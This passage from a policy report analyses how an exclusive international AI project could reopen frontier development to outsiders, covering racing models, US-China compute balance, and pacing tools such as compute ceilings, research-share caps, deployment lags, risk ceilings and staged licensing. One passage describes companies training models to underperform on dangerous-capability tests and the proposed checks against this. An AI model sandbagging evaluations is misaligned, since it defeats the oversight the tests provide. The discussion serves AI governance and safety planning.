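A body with a small lead could not contain the others, and they would have to guess one another's intentions. A compute threshold might make this situation harder to manage by holding many actors at about the same level. Gan points out that when actors are equal, any one that secretly advances is immediately ahead. How destabilizing this would be depends on how long it takes to build a decisive lead.

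Suppose a full-speed project would need 12 months to do that with the compute outsiders had when the phase began. By Gan's formula, it would need about eight months at the opening if their compute had tripled, and about 16 days if it had grown a thousandfold. In Gan's main example, an agreement between countries needs a window of almost seven months. A modest stock of extra chips might therefore leave outsiders time to restrain one another, but a huge one would not.

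The project's collapse could be worse than a reopening of competition while the project holds a small lead. If the project broke up and several members kept copies of its best model, they would all start at the frontier with the same methods, and none would have a lead. MacAskill's plan to divide the encrypted weights among the founding members would prevent this only if none of them had secretly obtained a complete copy.

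### Why the number of projects matters

In his Forethought essay, Davidson treats the number of projects that could run a fast intelligence explosion as a separate danger from the explosion's speed. Each additional project raises the chance that one starts. As a made-up example, if each project had a 2% chance of starting one in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be 2% with one project and 18% with ten. Davidson also worries that if Europe caught up, it and China could jointly run an explosion that the United States could not stop.

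More competitors can also change how each one behaves. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models companies that choose how much of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any company ruins them all, but only one wins the commercial prize for leadership. A company will accept another month of delay only if the delay lowers the total hazard by enough. With *N* companies, the required reduction is

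*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *r* is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), *κ* is how strongly an earlier finish improves the odds of winning (0.075 a month), and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value (half, with three companies). The first term grows with *N* because each company counts only its own share of the danger. The second grows because there are more rivals to take the prize from.

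| Who decides the pace | Hazard reduction required for a month's delay | Compute spent on capability research | Time from automated coding to AI better than top experts | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rule for all companies | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two rivals | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three rivals | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four rivals | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

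A single developer has no competitors and bears all the danger itself, so by the same formula it would choose the slow pace in the first row. This is the theoretical case for an exclusive phase. Most of the added risk comes with the first two or three competitors. A fifth adds no further risk in the table's version of the model, because four already use all the compute they can for capability research.

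Because Gan set the incentive to win so that three rivals would spend half their compute on capability research, the table is not evidence that real companies behave this way. The main version of the model also assumes that adding companies does not by itself add danger. In another version, each company adds some danger of its own. Companies may then race less hard as their number grows beyond three, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five companies.

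A large enough lead for the body could weaken this rivalry. In Gan's model, a company one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins 55% of the time, and the rivals still gain almost as much from finishing a month earlier as they would in an even race. With a five-year lead, the company wins about 98% of the time, and the rivals' gain from that month falls to about a tenth. A one-year lead for the body would therefore do little to calm the outsiders, unless they also expected the body to stop them.

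People who are losing may take more risks instead of giving up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links unsafe choices to being behind. The finding came from exploratory analysis of a short, simplified race in which the risk fell only on the person taking it. It is weak evidence about governments and companies, but it suggests that outsiders who start far behind might do the same.

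The body also wouldn't slow the others much by setting an example. When one of Gan's three companies slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their capability research only from 50% to 35% of their compute. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, whereas it falls to 6% if all three slow down.

### When rivals can stop

Several competing projects would not necessarily race until disaster, though. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two rival firms whose progress raises the risk of a disaster that would end both businesses. Once the risk is high enough, each wants to stop if the other does. If each can immediately see the other stop, both stop at a definite point, but never before a monopolist would. The upper limit on how far they go also holds for more than two firms, because each knows that the others will see it stop and have reason to follow.

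This result depends on firms being able to watch and trust one another. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, both may go on until disaster strikes. If each thinks its rival is probably a fanatic who will never stop, disaster is certain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Such delays and distrust seem more likely after a collapse that ends inspections than after an opening that keeps them, and harder to avoid among thirty projects than between two.

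How capable the firms' AI already is may matter too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms at the same level both pause if their AI is only slightly more capable than current safety methods can handle, but they race if it is far more capable. A surge that carried several outsiders that far before they could react might therefore remove their reason to stop.

Sharing every discovery would remove the advantage of going first, so in Gan's model, companies that immediately publish all their capability findings slow down to the pace of the common rule. But real companies would publish late and keep some results private, and foreign rivals could read whatever they published.

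### Which country would win

Sharing can also change who wins. Davidson worries that Plan A would bring China close to the United States in compute and algorithms. This concern applies even if both countries destroy their data centres after a breakdown. China would return to its old disadvantage in chips, but it would still have the published algorithms and probably the latest chip technology. Davidson also thinks China has an industrial advantage. In his Forethought essay, he says Chinese dominance would probably lead to a single global dictator, and he wants versions of the plan that do more to preserve the present balance. Anthropic likewise argues that democracies have a substantial lead in compute and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

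The balance of chips also affects whether an agreement can last. On Davidson's figures, China's compute would rise from a tenth of the American total before Plan A to 57% of it in 2040. *Agreements Have a Clock* gives a formula for the lead needed to make a pause workable at the start. If the follower copies nothing, the United States would need a lead of about three months over a rival with a tenth of its compute, and eight months over one with 57%. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts China's best models several months or more behind America's. Published research would shrink that lead, while China's growing share of compute would increase the lead the United States needs.

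Brookings also reports that Chinese policymakers want to use AI across the economy and are not aiming for AGI. If that remained true, China might be slower to join a race. But its aims could change quickly if an American-led body showed that AGI was possible.

How an exclusive phase affected national power would depend on which countries belonged to the project. China is not among the founding members in MacAskill's plan, so good security would keep it from learning the project's methods. The balance of power would shift mainly within the coalition, as Dutch, Japanese or South Korean engineers on the project gained knowledge that only a few companies have today. If China joined a worldwide consortium like MAGIC, Chinese engineers would learn the same methods as the Americans, and Davidson's worry would apply directly.

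Chips could shift the balance even if the methods stayed secret. A country that hosted many of the data centres for permitted AI would be in a much stronger position when competition reopened than when the exclusive phase began. Governments that expected to lose from this would have a reason to delay the reopening, or to leave the arrangement early while their own companies still held most of the chips.

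## Ways to slow the surge at the opening

The members of an exclusive project could let outsiders compete again without lifting every limit on the same day. Most ideas for this come from the 2026 debate about "pacing", which means deliberately slowing the development of frontier AI. Those proposals concern companies already developing AI at full speed, often only American ones. Some of the rules would work much less well at an opening, because they would apply to developers who had waited for years and might own far more chips than when they stopped. All the proposals depend on inspectors, so they could slow the surge at a planned opening but would be of little use after a collapse.

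### Raising the compute ceiling in steps

Suppose that outsiders may train with at most 10^27 FLOP when the exclusive phase ends. Members could double this limit every three months, as long as models trained at the current limit pass tests for dangerous abilities, such as automating AI research. A company with enough chips for a run of 10^28 FLOP would have to wait four doublings, or about a year, before it could use them all. A stricter exclusive phase needs a longer opening. If the body had lowered the limit to 2 × 10^26 FLOP during the phase, the same company would have to wait six doublings, or a year and a half.

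Inspectors would have to know how large each training run was and what the finished model could do. The size of a run is easier to verify. The United Nations scientific brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) considers it possible to verify the amount and allocation of compute now or in the near future, partly because compute is measurable and few companies have much of it.

Tests are easier to cheat, because a company that wants the next step could train its model to do badly on them. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested two checks. Testers could give the model extra training on the tested tasks to bring out hidden ability, and AI auditors could search the company's research for signs that it had taught the model to underperform.

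A ceiling could also be defined by loss, Pachocki's proposed yardstick for how well a model predicts text, and could rise when developers reached agreed milestones in monitoring their AI. But Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model that never wrote the letter Z would have infinite loss and could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might find it harder to tell whether a company that changed its training objective was cheating or doing research. Larsen and colleagues also think today's pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through later training alone, which a limit on pretraining would not prevent.

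A bigger weakness of ceilings is that research continues while the training runs wait. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls the result a "software overhang". Holding back training runs alone can delay dangerous capabilities very little. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed postponing a pretraining run by six weeks without stopping research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a median estimate that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though the estimate is probably a little low.

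Raising the ceiling in steps at an opening would release the backlog in several small bursts. These are easier to handle than one large burst if testers have enough time between them. But if the early steps permit only what outsiders can already do, most of the surge will come with the last step, as it did with the clothing quotas.

### Capping the share of compute used for research

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the research itself. Each AI company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by purpose, and publish how it divided its compute. An independent auditor would check the figures. Any job that helps capabilities would count as capability research, even if it also helps safety. In the paper's example, a company spends 64% of its compute on making AI more capable and 19% on serving customers. Under the rule, the share for capability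 research falls to 19% and the share for serving customers rises to 51%. The shares for safety research and monitoring for misuse also grow.

Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap, begun in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They call the estimate rough and think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use that year to set up a more durable arrangement, such as Plan A or MIRI's agreement.

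The auditor's job is difficult because a company could pay another firm to generate training data on chips outside the audit, or describe capability research as safety work. In a longer version on the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) accept that the basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but argue that extra measures could hold the error to about 6%. Companies might report every two weeks and describe about thirty randomly chosen projects that they had classed as something other than capability research. The report should carry legal liability, so that chief executives would want to be sure it was true.

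The cap also creates its own overhang, as Larsen and colleagues acknowledge, because a company can move its chips back to research when the rule ends. At a research elasticity of 0.5, raising research's share from 15% to 50% would immediately make research 1.8 times as fast. This jump is small compared with those that years of chip purchases could cause, but it means the cap would have to rise gradually too.

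A related rule would make companies do their research with older AI. The AI Futures Project suggested a lag of nine months. Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much better model may help build its successors. Lifland expects this waiting period, if it began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, to delay full automation of AI research by about two months and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge compute caps about as good as lags or slightly better, and would ideally combine them. A cap slows research at once, while a lag has more effect later.

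A lag could be especially useful at an opening if the body shared its models. Outsiders could sell services based on them immediately, but could not use them for research until the lag had passed. To enforce this, inspectors would have to check what each AI system was being used for, which is more intrusive than counting chips.

### Why a fixed share becomes too loose

A cap that works well in 2027 might do almost nothing after a long exclusive phase. The reason is a result in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that Gan calls the replay identity. A developer who starts late and has more chips can match the original pace with a smaller share of them. If the original share was *x*₀ and compute grows at rate *G*, a developer starting *τ* months late needs only

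*x*₀ × e^(−*Gτ*)

Gan's company normally spends half its compute on capability research, and its compute doubles every six months. After a year it has four times as much, so one eighth of it is enough to reach every capability level exactly a year later than on the original path. After five years it has 1,024 times as much, and about 0.05% is enough to reach each level five years late.

Gan examined how a company could use the compute this frees. It could spend the first year entirely on safety research, then replay the original path while spending the leftover compute on more safety research. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, this would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 2%, but customers would get nothing for 30 months. A less drastic plan starts with seven and a half months of safety research, then splits compute between capabilities (21%), safety (40%) and customers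 (39%). It would leave a risk of 8%.

We can use the identity to work out how tight a cap has to be at an opening. The next table gives the time from automated coding to AI better than top experts, which is 18 months at full speed without a wait. The figures are this report's own calculations from Gan's formula, assuming an elasticity of 0.5 and compute that doubles every six months during and after the wait.

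| Share of compute allowed for capability research | Time needed after a one-year wait | Time needed after a five-year wait |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no effective cap) | 11 months | 1.0 month |
| 15% | 17 months | 1.7 months |
| 12.5% | 18 months | 1.9 months |
| 1% | 35 months | 5.9 months |
| 0.05% | 59 months | 18 months |

A 15% cap almost restores the original pace after one year and adds about three weeks after five. With an elasticity of 0.7, the cap would lengthen the passage from about 10 days to 22.

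Auditors could not enforce a cap of 0.05%. If Dean and Larsen's 6% error means 6% of a company's total compute, the company could hide over a hundred times its allowance and finish in less than three months instead of 18. So after a long exclusive phase with fast growth in chips, members would need to limit the total amount of research compute instead of its share. Each outsider's limit could start at the amount it used for research when the phase began and double every six months.

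Inspectors could enforce such a limit by allowing research only in a few registered data centres. Chips elsewhere would have to be unable to train anything. The AI Futures Project's August proposals mention refitting data centres so that they can only run finished models, and installing network taps, though engineers still have to develop the technology. The rule would fail if outsiders moved chips out of the refitted sites, or if running finished models turned out to be enough for research.

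This matters much less if few chips have accumulated. If the outsiders' compute had only tripled in five years, they could match the original pace with a sixth of that compute. A 15% cap would then be slightly stricter than necessary and would stretch the passage from 12 months to nearly 19.

The form of the limit also affects which countries gain. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts America's AI compute at about nine times China's. If both countries limited research to 15% of their compute, American developers would still have more compute for research than China has for everything. An equal limit on each country's total research compute would remove that advantage, so the United States would probably resist it. A limit based on what each developer had before the exclusive phase would roughly preserve the old balance, but China and any new companies would object.

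### A monthly limit on risk

The rules above limit speed in order to limit danger. The AI Futures Project also proposes limiting danger directly, with a cap on risk of, for example, 1% a month for each company. Outside assessors with the same access as a company's employees would estimate the chance that its work in the coming period would cause an existential catastrophe, and the government would average their estimates. A company above the cap would have to slow down, withdraw a dangerous model or find a safer method.

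Assessors could let outsiders move quickly through capability levels that the body had already explored, then slow them down beyond its frontier. This could suit an opening better than a fixed share. The AI Futures Project notes that most of the delay from a constant cap comes at fairly low capability levels, when extra time is least valuable.

But a limit of 1% a month for each developer allows a high total risk if there are many developers. If three developers each used their full allowance and the risks were independent, the chance of catastrophe would be about 30% over a year. With ten developers it would be about 70%. Members would have to limit the total risk and divide it among all the developers they admit, so each new developer would reduce the others' allowances.

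Nobody can measure the risk directly, so assessors applying a risk ceiling would have to judge AI that did not yet exist, under pressure from companies that wanted to continue. Governments could also use such a vague standard to punish a company they disliked, which is harder under a compute cap that is the same for all. The AI Futures Project described risk ceilings in August as its best guess at the ideal system, but Lifland wrote in December that the team preferred caps on research compute for now.

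The delay under a risk ceiling is also unpredictable, because the dates depend on when the risk is low enough. A rule about compute fixes the dates but lets the risk vary. In Gan's scenario, a ceiling of about 1.6% a month for each of three companies delays development by a year. The delay grows to 25 months if safety research is half as productive as Gan assumes, and to 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. The assessors might therefore make outsiders who had been promised an opening wait another four years.

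The body could shorten that delay by doing the safety research beforehand. To meet the ceiling, Gan's company has to make its final model about 57 times safer than it would be with no safety knowledge. That would take at least 17 months with all the company's compute, or about four years at the ordinary rate of safety research. A body that spent a five-year exclusive phase on this research could in principle finish it before the opening, but that would shorten the delay only if the knowledge also protected the models that outsiders built.

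### Licensing a few developers at a time

Members could also admit two or three developers, watch them for a year, and then admit more. Inspectors could give each newcomer much more attention than if thirty started at once. If a serious accident occurred, members could stop issuing licences while most outsiders were still under the old ban.

Amodei's proposals for American law describe some of the procedures this would need. Lifland quotes them and mostly agrees. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or testers licensed by them would examine the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. The government could block a training run or a release through a defined legal process. Lifland thinks any procedure would involve disputed judgment calls, because the science of assessing these risks is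 still poor, but prefers this system to letting companies judge their own work.

To enforce licences, inspectors would have to find unlicensed training runs and make sure licensed companies weren't doing research for others. They would also have to protect each newcomer's models from theft, since a stolen model would let an unlicensed developer skip much of the wait.

Admitting developers slowly would do less to prevent racing. In Gan's model of competing companies, two or three rivals are enough to create most of the added risk, so licensing three developers would be dangerous without a common limit on their speed. Developers still waiting would also keep buying chips. If their compute tripled every year and members admitted one group a year, the fifth group would start with 81 times as much compute as the first. Members would have to set a tighter limit on the share of compute each later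 group used for research, or restrict its chips while it waited.

The companies admitted first would profit from keeping others out. Thompson observed in September that slowing frontier AI development might be a sincere aim, but would also be strategically useful to the leading companies. Licence holders might exaggerate the danger of every new applicant, and the assessors would depend on them for information about the newest models. The members could reduce this problem by setting the dates and conditions for later licences before anyone had received one.

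### Releasing safety methods first

The body could publish its tests, monitoring tools and control methods a year before the opening, and keep its methods for building stronger AI secret for longer. Outsiders would then have time to try the safety methods on the models they were already allowed to run.

Somebody would have to separate safety methods from capability methods. The AI Futures Project proposes a partial solution for ordinary companies, which would require each one to spend a minimum share of its compute on safety research and publish the results and most of the code. A company that used this compute for capability research would fund that work alone but share the benefit with its competitors, so auditors would not have to distinguish the two kinds of research precisely. The required share might start at 5%, low enough that misusing all of it would do little harm, and rise to 25%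 if the scheme worked.

An exclusive body lacks that incentive because it has no close competitors. Its papers could still teach outsiders how to build stronger AI, so independent reviewers could estimate how much each method would speed up outsiders' research and hold back those that would help a lot. However, a monitoring tool often depends on the design of the model it monitors. If the reviewers removed everything that revealed the design, outsiders might not be able to use the tool. The AI Futures Project sees a similar problem with compulsory publication, since companies might keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it.

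Early release is also worth less if old methods fail on newer AI. Gan calculates that if a company stops for a year at the start to do safety research, the chance of catastrophe falls by 60 percentage points if all the knowledge stays useful as the company's AI improves, but by only 44 if half of it is still useful at the end.

Outsiders would need compute to adapt the safety methods they received. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking compute for safety from customers with taking it from capability research. Taking it from customers and using more of it early reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the original danger is lower. This is within one percentage point of the result from the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research. Committing the compute before anyone knows which safety methods will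 work has little downside, unless the safety work also makes AI more capable. So members could require outsiders to set aside compute for safety from the first day, and outsiders could use it to adapt the published methods.

### Whether a gradual end is really an end

A company that has waited five years might object that these limits effectively continue the ban, since the body would still be ahead, inspectors would still be in the data centres, and others would still decide how fast the company could go. Investors might not return if they thought the limits would last. wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that AI depends on the momentum of investment, and that progress will be very hard to restart once that momentum is gone. If so, a slow opening could make a temporary monopoly permanent.

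KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks people are unlikely to stop AI development and then fail to restart it for an extremely long time, because they would not forget about something so valuable. This is a good reply to the fear that humanity would give up advanced AI altogether, but it is less help to an excluded company, since the international body could supply all the AI the world wanted.

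Limiting speed is different from imposing a ban. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks it would be a blunder to halt AI and then resume in a worse position, but sees pacing as a choice of speed that people can change as they learn more. Under a gradual opening, outsiders could build frontier AI, sell it and eventually overtake the body. A limit set by the replay identity would still let them develop at the pace they could have managed before the exclusive phase. They would lose only the extra speed from chips they accumulated while waiting. Larsen and colleagues say that overhangs in general do no harm if people lift the limits slowly enough that nobody ever uses the whole overhang at once.

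The objection is much stronger against rules without dates, such as a risk ceiling that nobody knows how to meet, especially if the body helps decide whether outsiders have met it. The body would have a strong interest in finding them unsafe. Members could agree from the start that limits rise on fixed dates unless two-thirds of the votes are against it, so that outsiders would not need the body's permission for each step. But a limit might then rise before anyone knew whether the previous step had been safe.
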